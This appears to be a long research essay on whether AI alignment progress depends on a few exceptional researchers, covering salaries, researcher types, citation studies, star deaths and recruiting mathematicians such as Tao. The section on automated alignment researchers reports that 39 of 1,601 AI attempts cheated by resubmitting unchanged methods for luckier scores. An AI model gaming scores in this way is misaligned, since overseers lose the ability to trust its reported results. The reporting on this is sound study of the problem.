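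Ngo's impression of the field's early members comes from conversations and reputation. He has said that his picture of who matters relies partly on gossip, and that he might just be pessimistic. He has also suggested explanations that do not require the early members to be unusually able. One is that they benefited from the early years of blogging, when new ideas and the people interested in them could easily come together. Another is that the founders of a way of thinking will always seem brilliant at using it. He also counts skill at blogging and at changing public opinion, not just technical research.

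Someone who ran about eight retreats for roughly 60 people in 2022 and 2023 judged that only two of them had a good grasp of the main ideas in alignment. The organiser both chose the ideas and judged who understood them, so the count is one person's impression of how much newcomers knew. It is very weak evidence of how much they could achieve, because people can learn ideas they have not yet met.

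### What very high pay can prove

The very high salaries of a few AI researchers might look like better evidence, because companies are spending their own money. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), most researchers at leading companies earn about a million dollars a year. The best-paid earn over ten times that, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. If pay were proportional to ability, and someone at the 99.9th percentile earned a hundred times the median, σ would be about 1.5 and the top 1 per cent would supply 20 per cent of the total.

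Pay need not be proportional to ability, though. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect" that turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay. It occurs only when one person's work reaches a very large market and buyers cannot replace quality with quantity. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received far more attention than the runner-up. A team could not have matched his result by entering two slower runners.

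Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and they all use the same few models, so a small improvement reaches everyone at once. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from a model, and the best available researcher would make it 1 per cent more valuable than the second best would. That difference is worth $200 million a year, so the company could pay the better researcher $100 million more and still gain, even if the two are almost equally good.

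A shortage of computing power produces the second condition. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. The superstar is only one and a half times as good by this measure, but hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they all end up with the same two insights.

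Companies also have reasons to pay for things other than research ability. A researcher who leaves a competitor brings knowledge of expensive experiments, and many of the best-paid researchers manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay huge sums for a slightly better chance of winning it. A hundredfold difference in pay is therefore compatible with either a large or a small difference in ability, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly. This uncertainty also weakens the earlier estimate a little, because Kokotajlo and Lifland cited salary differences as one reason for thinking researchers vary greatly.

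Salaries are an even less reliable measure of ability in alignment research. Some alignment research improves products that companies sell, but a theoretical result about systems that do not yet exist may earn nothing for years, however important it is. A company could therefore pay two alignment researchers almost the same even if one is far more likely to solve the alignment problem.

### Different kinds of researcher

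People who hire alignment researchers tend to describe ability differently from the estimates so far, which treat it as a single quantity. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues ("yams" is a forum username) interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other experts for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. They sorted researchers into three kinds, but stressed that few people fit neatly into one.

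Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, link theory to experiments and come up with new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimenters who test ideas quickly and learn from each result. They include Ethan Perez, whom the interviewers credit with major contributions to many different projects. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators, because they make the people around them more productive.

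The spread of ability probably differs for each kind of researcher. According to yams and colleagues, inexperienced connectors tend to contribute very little, whereas experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. Even an inexperienced iterator can do useful work on somebody else's project. So a few connectors could account for most of the value that connectors produce, while the value of iterators' work could be much more evenly spread. This is only an impression from interviews, since no one measured what either group had produced.

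Connectors are also the hardest to spot. An employer can compare two iterators by how many good papers each has written in the same time, or how quickly each finishes a programming test. A few interviewees thought tests of general intelligence or programming would identify connectors too, but most did not. The most widely supported method was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks.

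In 2024, most organisations wanted iterators. Companies had long lists of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and did not want a second connector. Organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most of all. One of the interviewers later said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. This does not mean that connectors are less valuable, because, as a reader of the study objected, asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

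Several interviewees looking for managers with good research taste had noticed that people with strong taste and vision tended to be worse at compromise and collaboration. If that is true in general, few people will be outstanding at everything, and the spread in overall ability will be narrower than the spread of each skill suggests. But the pattern could come from how organisations hire. If they hire people who are either brilliant or easy to work with, and turn away those who are neither, the two qualities will seem opposed among their staff even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

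MATS carried out another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. The main shortage was now senior people who could supervise others. Organisations had money and plenty of talented junior applicants, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few of them well. The organisations therefore hired very selectively and relied mostly on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Some interviewees said that even a three-month research project was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

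A shortage of supervisors is weak evidence that ability is very uneven. Any fast-growing field will have many beginners and few experienced people, even if all the beginners are equally able and will become good supervisors in time. MATS's description of research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive one to develop is more direct evidence, because it suggests that experience alone does not reliably produce taste.

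Organisations still wanted iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. MATS also heard that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones did, because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed. If the same is true of research, AI tools could widen the gap between people with good judgement and everyone else, even if nobody's ability changes.

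There may therefore be no single ranking of alignment researchers. Who ranks highest depends on the work that needs doing, which can change within a few years. A prize for a new approach to alignment would mostly reward connectors, while a prize for the best experiments would favour iterators. Neither would do much to find the supervisors that organisations were short of in 2025, because someone who makes ten other researchers more productive may have no work of their own to enter.

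## Whether progress depends on a few people or on many

Even if a few alignment researchers are far better than the rest, the field's progress may not depend on them. Whether it does depends on how different people's work combines.

Progress could be the sum of everyone's work. Tests for dangerous behaviour may add up this way, since each new test can catch something the others miss. If progress works this way, ten ordinary researchers can replace one who does ten times the usual amount of work.

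Progress could instead depend on the single best idea. If somebody finds a training method that reliably makes AI systems safe, the second-best method adds little, and many mediocre ideas can't replace a good one.

Or progress could be limited by the slowest step in the research. Researchers have to state a problem, propose a method, test it, and check that it still works on more capable systems. If they can check only ten methods a year, they gain nothing by proposing 200 instead of 20.

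### From 100 researchers to 1,000

Suppose a field of 100 researchers recruits 900 more of the same average ability. If progress is the sum of each researcher's contribution, it becomes ten times as fast, however unevenly ability is spread. This is optimistic, because people in a larger field duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. To account for such losses, the AI Futures Project's model uses the square root of coding labour by default. By that rule, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times (√10) as fast.

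If only the best idea counts, and we assume for now that the best researcher has it, the gain from adding researchers depends on σ, the spread of ability. The chance that all *n* researchers fall below a level *z* is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, and setting this to one half gives the typical position of the best one. That is 2.46 standard deviations above the median for 100 people and 3.20 for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 people therefore makes the best idea e^(0.74σ) times as good, which is 1.4 times for a σ of 0.42, the estimate for research taste at AI companies. A tenfold improvement would require a σ of about 3.1, in which case the top 1 per cent of people would produce nearly 80 per cent of the total.

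The table compares hiring 900 ordinary recruits with finding one star (a person at the 99.9th percentile). Each figure is the factor by which the total grows or the best idea improves.

| σ | Sum, 900 recruits | Sum, one star | Best idea, 900 recruits | Best idea, one star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.13 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

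Even with the modest spread in the first row, one star is worth almost as much as 900 recruits if only the best idea counts, but three or four average people if everyone's work adds up.

Luck changes this comparison a lot. Suppose each person has one idea, with luck multiplying its value as in the physics model. With a σ of 0.42, the 900 recruits now make the best idea 2.2 times as good, while the star improves it by only about 5 per cent, because the recruits bring 900 more chances to be lucky and the star brings one. With a σ of 1.5, the star makes the best idea 1.8 times as good, compared with 3.7 times for the recruits. So even if a field depends on its best ideas, the case for searching for stars also requires that ability vary a lot compared with luck, or that stars get many more attempts than other people.

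When research is a chain of steps, the gain from adding people depends on which steps they work on. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers can supervise others, and each has time for four juniors. The other 80 researchers take up all of that time, so another 900 who need supervision add nothing until some of them learn to supervise. If a fifth of the 900 can already supervise, the field's output grows tenfold. A star who works on the slowest step can help a great deal, but only until another step becomes the slowest. If a field can propose 15 methods a year and check ten, someone who triples its capacity for checking will speed it up by half, because it still proposes only 15.

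### Does great science rest on ordinary science?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", in the translation printed in The Spectator (1972). Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that important work builds mainly on earlier important work.

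The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up whose work it cited. The blog Nintil gives their main results:

| Group of physicists | Share of physicists | Share of the citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the nine top departments | 21% | 60% |
| Authors with more than 60 citations of their own | 8% | 43% |
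| Winners of at least one award | 26% | 70% |

Less important papers also drew mainly on the work of elite physicists. The Coles concluded that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists.

They acknowledged that important papers sometimes cite obscure scientists, but replied that such people are easier to replace. Replacing Murray Gell-Mann, who won a Nobel Prize for his theory of elementary particles, would be much harder than replacing a scientist he cited once. Citations cannot settle this argument, because it is about what would have happened without certain people. Even if 70 out of 100 scientists turn out to have contributed nothing, a funder can save their salaries only by knowing in advance which 70.

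Two critics, the MacRoberts, objected that reference lists are incomplete. An author who relies on a well-known paper may cite it but not the ten lesser papers that made it possible. The blogger who writes Nintil has read thousands of papers and thinks this is now uncommon. He also expects that complete reference lists would favour the elite even more, because scientists often use famous methods without citing their inventors.

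*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) reports a much larger test. It examined about 868,000 papers from 2003, with 9.8 million references, and ranked both the papers and the works they cited by citation count. Highly cited papers make up a large share of reference lists by definition, so the informative comparison is between the reference lists of successful and unsuccessful papers. Papers in the top 1 per cent cited other top papers more often than less successful papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

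To check whether authors simply cite papers that are already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how famous they would become. The results barely changed. This does not rule out favouritism towards well-known people, because an author could still have recognised a famous name on a new paper. Bornmann and colleagues also found that top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and they say nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it.

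Stephen Cole later found evidence against cutting the number of scientists. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), he and Meyer counted the new assistant professors hired by American physics departments each year from 1963 to 1975, a period when hiring rose sharply and then fell sharply. The proportion whose work received at least one citation within three years of their appointment stayed roughly constant. If departments had been running out of good candidates, that proportion should have been lower in the larger cohorts. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute grows in step with the number who enter the field.

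Although one citation is a low bar, 45 per cent of those hired from 1963 to 1965 received none in 11 years. The finding shows that a field can grow without lowering the quality of its recruits, but not that discoveries increase at the same rate. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy surveys several indicators and finds that the numbers of scientists and papers have risen substantially without a matching rise in discoveries that replace older ones. Discoveries therefore don't seem to grow in proportion to the number of scientists, though this could be because the remaining problems are harder as well as because scientists duplicate each other's work.

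### What happens when a star dies

Removing a scientist from a field and watching what happens would be the ideal way to learn how much that person matters. Sudden deaths come close to this experiment because they are unrelated to how well the field was doing.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the co-authors of 112 academic stars who died young and unexpectedly. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. Co-authors working on similar questions lost the most, while friendship and location mattered less. For a star with 50 collaborators, the combined loss would equal the whole output of 2.5 to 4 of them, on top of the star's own work. The stars made a real contribution to other people's research, but their collaborators kept more than nine-tenths of their own output on average.

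A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived on. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors had not worked in the subfield before.

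Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

The results count against the idea that a field stops when its best person leaves, but they don't show that stars are unnecessary. Most of these scientists had already established their reputations, and the newcomers may have built on the stars' work. The results may also apply less well to alignment. The life sciences have many researchers who can move into a promising area when it opens up. Alignment has only a few hundred researchers, and if only three of them understand a line of research, there may be nobody to replace one who leaves.

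### The disagreement within alignment

In a 2024 postmortem on the field of AI alignment, the researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field works on easy problems. He compared its members to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Easy problems yield visible results, which attract funding and recruits, so the field fills up with people who work on them, while the problems that determine whether powerful AI will be safe get little attention.

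This implies that growth in the field does little for the step that most limits progress. In Wentworth's view, another thousand people working on easier problems instead of the hard ones would add almost nothing. But his diagnosis does not by itself show that progress depends on a few exceptional people. That would be true only if few people were able to work on the hard problems at all. If many researchers could do this work but avoid it because nobody pays for slow work, funders could fix the problem by paying for it.

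An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as a rare exception, shared some of his worries but thought the blanket dismissal was silly. He defended research on overseeing AI systems through debate, and argued that frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour probably influence policy more than deep theory does. If he is right, some of the work Wentworth discounts does help, by influencing policy. Another reader agreed with Wentworth but noted that funders have trouble deciding whom to support if good work looks unimpressive for years.

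Supporters of mass recruitment want to bring thousands of people into alignment research. One of them counted about 150 full-time technical safety researchers at the time and thought the field would probably need tens of thousands for several decades. She argued that most scientific breakthroughs come after thousands of people have tried and failed, so slow progress by so few researchers is no surprise. She also argued that alignment had only a handful of research agendas, and that more people would produce more agendas, raising the odds that one is right.

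A critic replied that a company with a hard technical problem sends its best people and supports them well, rather than sending 10,000 people. He thought newcomers were already making things worse by taking up the time of those most likely to make progress. Research groups had multiplied, but he saw almost no new agendas, and nearly all the existing ones were at least five years old. He also said that large groups tend towards conformity, which can cancel out the benefit of having more people to explore.

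She offered other explanations for the lack of new agendas. The field's founders had to invent their own because there were none to join, whereas later arrivals could pick an existing one. Newcomers might also defer too much to senior researchers. She doubted that the field's size was the problem, since start-ups produce more innovation when there are more of them. The critic answered that start-ups can measure their success in money, at least in the long run, which lets thousands of people work towards the same end without close supervision. He said that alignment had no comparable measure and that most newcomers seemed confused about what the problem was.

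This is probably the most important point in their exchange. A field that can measure success well can use many people, because it can keep whatever works and discard the rest. Otherwise, somebody has to judge which work is worth doing, and the field can grow only as fast as its supply of good judges.

Both sides can cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A post urging the field to spend far more on finding talent cited John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the project, as the kind of person governments once spared no expense to support. A commenter pointed out that about 130,000 other people worked on it too. Both facts are consistent with a project in which a few people produced designs that others could not have, and thousands made the materials needed to build them.

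### Where well-known results came from

The authors of well-known alignment research give a rough test of these positions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite five works that show the range:

| Work | Year | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: how to get a model to report what it knows | 2021 | 3 |
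| AI control: testing safeguards against models that may be working against their developers | 2023 | 4 |
| The refusal direction: a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests | 2024 | 7 |
| Petri: a tool that puts models in simulated situations to see whether they misbehave | 2025 | 8 |
| Measuring progress on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge | 2022 | 46 |

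Small teams wrote four of the five works, and Samuel Bowman and Buck Shlegeris each wrote or co-wrote at least three of the works that Chen and colleagues cite. This fits the belief that a few people do the hard parts, and is no evidence that a good result needs hundreds of researchers.

However, author lists are crude evidence. They do not show who had the idea, and a company may credit everyone who built the model used in an experiment. The sample also comes from one paper, most of whose authors work at Anthropic, so it favours people Anthropic knows. It includes only successes, and small teams have surely written most of the forgotten alignment papers too, in which case more small teams would produce more successes.

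"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the most interesting case for the view that progress depends on a few exceptional researchers. Its three authors, including Paul Christiano, stated a hard problem clearly enough for others to work on it. Five years later, Chen and colleagues still list the problem among the tasks that are hard to supervise. The case is therefore better evidence that a few people can define a field's problems than that they can solve them.

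Other evidence suggests that progress depends on many people. Chen and colleagues could run their study only because many separate teams had built benchmarks (standard scored tests) for lying, flattery, leaking private information and other kinds of misbehaviour. Together these benchmarks gave researchers something to aim at, though none was a breakthrough on its own. But this kind of work also fits Wentworth's complaint, because it makes progress easiest on the problems people already know how to measure.

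### When AI systems supply the labour

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how much of this research AI systems can now do. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small open model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, and received a score. The copies shared their results and could build on each other's methods for up to 48 hours.

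A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve results on all of them to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen.

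For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. All 28 had written a paper on at least one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, but could not test and revise it. On all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

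Anthropic reports that on deception the automated researchers' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the average idea from six people closed 20 per cent. Anthropic puts the method's advantage over the best human idea at only 20 per cent.

The number of attempts explains much of the difference. The AI researchers tried roughly 150 methods per failure, while people submitted about four ideas per failure for the seven failures they covered. Even if all the scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. The AI researchers could also learn from each attempt, and some of their best scores must have been lucky measurements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

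According to the study, its 28 participants "may not represent the strongest alignment researchers", and people at leading companies may have more time, resources and reason to develop better ideas. The study therefore cannot show whether an exceptional person would have beaten the AI researchers. It does show that on problems with a good way to score results, cheap, repeated trial and error can outdo one-shot ideas from experienced people. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150.

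Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing where to start. They gave 30 new runs one human idea each and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five AI researchers five different human ideas did not help either, and runs that explored a wider range of methods did no better than narrower ones. A lack of human direction or variety does not seem to limit progress on measurable problems.

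However, the AI researchers were mostly improving ideas that people had already had. Both groups had read the same published research, so the experiment did not test how they would do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the automated methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a technique people had already published. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the sycophancy score fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they tried this only once.

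In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that their field had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If so, automation would let the field pursue more of them, and a different step would then limit progress. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems to find promising methods, and people to refine the results.

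The scarce human contribution would then be deciding what to measure and noticing when a score misleads. Some dangerous failures may be too new or rare to have a benchmark. For others, such as a model concealing what it knows, nobody yet has a score they can trust. Automated researchers could be dangerous there, because people might misjudge their work and miss mistakes. Even with clear scores and close monitoring, 39 of the 1,601 automated attempts involved cheating, most often resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

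It is unknown whether only a few people can do this remaining work, since Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a new failure or design a test for it. But their study suggests that prizes should not reward the best method on an existing benchmark. Such a prize might now go to whoever ran the most AI researchers, and its organiser would learn little about who has good judgement.

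## Whether top talent from other fields would do better

If a few excellent people could greatly speed up alignment research, a funder might look for them among the top researchers in other fields. The usual example is Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006. For years, people in AI safety joked about paying him to work on alignment.

In an online discussion in November 2021, someone seriously suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky that the mathematician Terence Tao be paid to work on alignment. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, replied that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up", but that according to all his advisers, nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He said MIRI had already found this to be true of university professors. The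 questioner thought Tao might be different and wanted someone to try.

In 2022, a forum user called P. drafted an email to Tao and asked other members for comments. The draft said that Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, both wanted Tao to work on alignment. Hassabis had said on a podcast that when AI came close to human ability, he would like to pause and assemble the world's best scientists, including Tao. Some readers thought the email sounded like an order from a stranger, and that Tao would ignore it as he ignores messages from cranks. Others worried that repeated approaches would use up his patience. P. decided to leave the approach to someone with a better chance of reaching him, and nobody in the discussion reported what happened next.

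### A fellowship for the world's best

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) turned the joke into a detailed proposal, mostly written in 2021 and 2022. Colbourn suggested paying people such as Tao about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment. Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one talking to alignment researchers. Those who became absorbed in the problem would be offered the full year and paid whether or not they made progress.

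Colbourn thought a lone genius had a better chance with alignment than with climate change. Even a brilliant new energy source would need a huge number of people to build and install it, whereas a proof that solved alignment would only have to convince a small group, who could apply it to the first very powerful AI system. This assumes the solution is a single idea, which is the case where one exceptional person matters most. If alignment instead needs years of testing and correction, it is more like climate change than Colbourn thought.

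Colbourn also expected newcomers to catch up quickly, perhaps after a week with an introductory reading list, because the field was so young. But he saw a serious danger that the fellows would end up helping to make AI more capable. The main funders knew of the proposal, but none tried even the retreat. By the time he published it, he thought an international halt to developing advanced AI had become more urgent.

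### Does mathematical ability carry over?

The case for hiring Tao starts from the idea that general ability helps people succeed even in fields new to them. Leading mathematicians have shown extreme general ability, so some should excel at alignment. Olympiad scores do predict later success in mathematics, but that is the subject they test.

The strength of the argument depends on the correlation between mathematical ability and alignment ability. Suppose both follow bell curves, and a funder hires one-in-a-million mathematicians, who are 4.75 standard deviations above average at mathematics. Suppose an exceptional alignment researcher is one in 100,000, which means being at least 4.26 standard deviations above average at alignment. If the correlation is *r*, the mathematicians will on average be 4.75*r* standard deviations above average at alignment, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²)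 among them.

| Correlation | Chance that one such mathematician is exceptional at alignment | Hires needed to expect one | Cost at $5 million each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.15% | about 700 | $3.4bn |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 68 | $340m |
| 0.7 | 9% | 11 | $53m |

Nobody has measured the correlation between ability in mathematics and ability in alignment, and these figures are only illustrative. But even with a correlation of 0.5, a top mathematician would be about 1,500 times as likely as a random person to be exceptional at alignment, and the chance would still be only 1.5 per cent. Colbourn makes a similar point with Michael Jordan, who was the best basketball player in the world but could not reach the top in baseball. Even so, Colbourn thinks a funder who cannot measure ability in alignment directly should bet on people with outstanding records in other fields.

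In forum discussions of the idea, people disagreed about what Tao might lack. One sceptic thought that alignment was short of people who could use what they knew to model an unfamiliar area well enough to predict what would happen there. The sceptic argued that mathematicians work in areas others have already mapped, and that Tao would be a more exciting candidate if he forecast politics as a hobby. An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for inventing new areas, and that forecasting mostly means combining data with expert opinion. Another participant cited Tao's blog post on how a boat can sail into the wind as evidence that he can build good models of messy things. The sceptic then conceded that mathematical genius might be quite highly correlated with skill at alignment, but doubted that people could still apply it to alignment after a whole career in pure mathematics.

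Paul Christiano fits both views. He did extremely well in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and published in theoretical computer science before his well-known alignment research. But he moved into alignment early and by choice, so his success is weak evidence of how well an established mathematician would do if paid to work on it.

MIRI's history gives the sceptics some support. Between about 2012 and 2014, it presented alignment as a mathematical problem rather than a programming one, and tried to divide it into puzzles that mathematicians would enjoy. Someone who used to work on these questions, commenting on *mathematicians are feeling the doom* (2026), a forum post by an academic mathematician, said that the problem had turned out to be more conceptual than mathematical. In this commenter's experience, directing able people to the parts that matter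 has not worked, because few are willing to tolerate an unresolved question for years. Another commenter gave the example of theories of decision-making that need a way to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Somebody has to work out what such reasoning should look like before anyone can prove a theorem about it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that a funder who gave $5 million each to "a bunch of legible geniuses" from other fields, meaning people whose achievements are easy for others to recognise, should not expect great alignment work in return. He argued that such people made their names in fields where they could quickly find out whether a result was good, and might do much worse without that feedback. He also argued that they had chosen fields where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere, and that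 they would not know where the real difficulties in alignment lie or be able to tell good work from bad. He thought funders couldn't tell either, unless he checked everything for them.

His argument about career choice is weak when applied to mathematicians. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), Tsimerman began studying mathematics at university at 16, more than twenty years ago. Hardly anyone considered AI an urgent danger then, so Tsimerman's choice of field is little evidence of his judgement today.

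The point about feedback is stronger, although science does not always provide feedback quickly either. *Terence Tao*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Tao, notes in its introduction that a correct theory can take decades or longer to confirm, and may make worse predictions meanwhile. Copernicus, for example, put the sun at the centre but gave the planets circular orbits. So people can do great work without quick confirmation, but a funder who has to decide after a year whether to renew a fellowship cannot wait decades to find out who has done it.

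Colbourn accepts that Yudkowsky may be right but says someone should run the experiment. He would let leading alignment researchers choose whom to invite, so the choice would not rest on medals alone. But an experiment can settle the question only if somebody can recognise good alignment work, and Yudkowsky doubts this. If he is right about that, a funder could run the fellowship for a year and still not know whether it had worked.

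### Whether money can move people

Some mathematicians do change fields for well-paid jobs. A commenter on P.'s post mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who helped to find the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. He later left a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that the mathematician Jim Simons staffed largely with scientists. The firm's success suggests that mathematical talent can carry over to a very different subject, but traders learn quickly whether an idea makes money. The Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists by 2022, but Colbourn notes that all four continued with research close to their earlier work.

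Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, is a clearer case. He had written that he would need a specific technical problem to draw him into alignment. Readers of his blog then asked what it would take, and he answered that he would provisionally consider a year's leave for $500,000. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made him an offer. In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he was joining for a year, and he ended up staying for two.

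His main project was a watermark for text written by AI. A language model gives every possible next word a probability *p* and picks one at random according to these probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*). Each word still has probability *p* of being picked, so a reader sees no difference. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, and anyone with the key can check a long passage for this pattern. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it for ChatGPT when Aaronson left in 2024.

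This was elegant work, and he did it quickly in a field new to him. But a watermark helps people recognise AI-written text without changing the AI's goals, so it falls outside alignment. In a 2023 interview, Aaronson recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise the watermark and then ask for a mathematical definition of an AI loving humanity. Aaronson said he had little progress to report. His experience fits the worry about vague problems, since he succeeded once he had a task he could state precisely. It is only one case, though, and people who have spent their careers on alignment have not found such a definition either.

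### Mathematicians who have moved since

Tao has taken an interest in AI but has shown no public sign of taking up alignment. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he discusses mathematical discovery with the company's chief research officer.

Jacob Tsimerman is closer to the kind of researcher the proposals called for. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September, he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). Coefficient Giving started the institute with $10 million. It is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics, and plans its first research semester for January 2027. It aims to quantify the risks of AI (Hemmadi 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches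 AI safety institute*).

Tsimerman has a record of carrying ideas between distant fields. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) describes how he used a concept from mathematical logic to make progress in geometry. He thinks AI safety testing today amounts to asking a model to behave and checking that it does, until it has behaved for long enough. He would rather build stricter tests under controlled conditions, where a model cannot take certain actions until other conditions hold, though he admits this is much easier to say than to do. Somebody would still have to decide which actions and conditions matter, which may be harder than building the tests.

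His move shows that established researchers can change direction, but he did not need a huge offer to persuade him. The year before he won the medal, he had co-written a paper on how AI could kill most or all of humanity. According to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), he had also stopped supervising graduate students whose work did not involve AI, and wanted to work on safety because he thought it was the most important problem he could help solve.

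Mathematicians also have less to give up than they did in 2021. *mathematicians are feeling the doom* describes mathematicians who fear for their jobs and feel that their life's work no longer matters, now that AI systems can prove theorems that would once have made a career. Many senior researchers are leaving for AI companies. The author complains that some of them have not spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could destroy humanity, so their willingness to move does not mean they will work on alignment.

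Less famous researchers have moved as well. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which relays a New York Times report. He and his colleagues are looking for mathematics that would let people predict what an AI system will do. In late 2025, the University of Sydney hosted a programme of nearly six weeks for mathematicians interested in AI safety, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*. One mathematician has also published more than 100 pages of AI-generated open problems in AI safety for others to work on. These efforts show that mathematicians are interested, but it is too early to say whether they do better than people already in the field.

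### Outsiders who solved other people's problems

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from industrial research. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) covers 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers rewards for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them. About 30 per cent of the problems were solved. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely they were to win.

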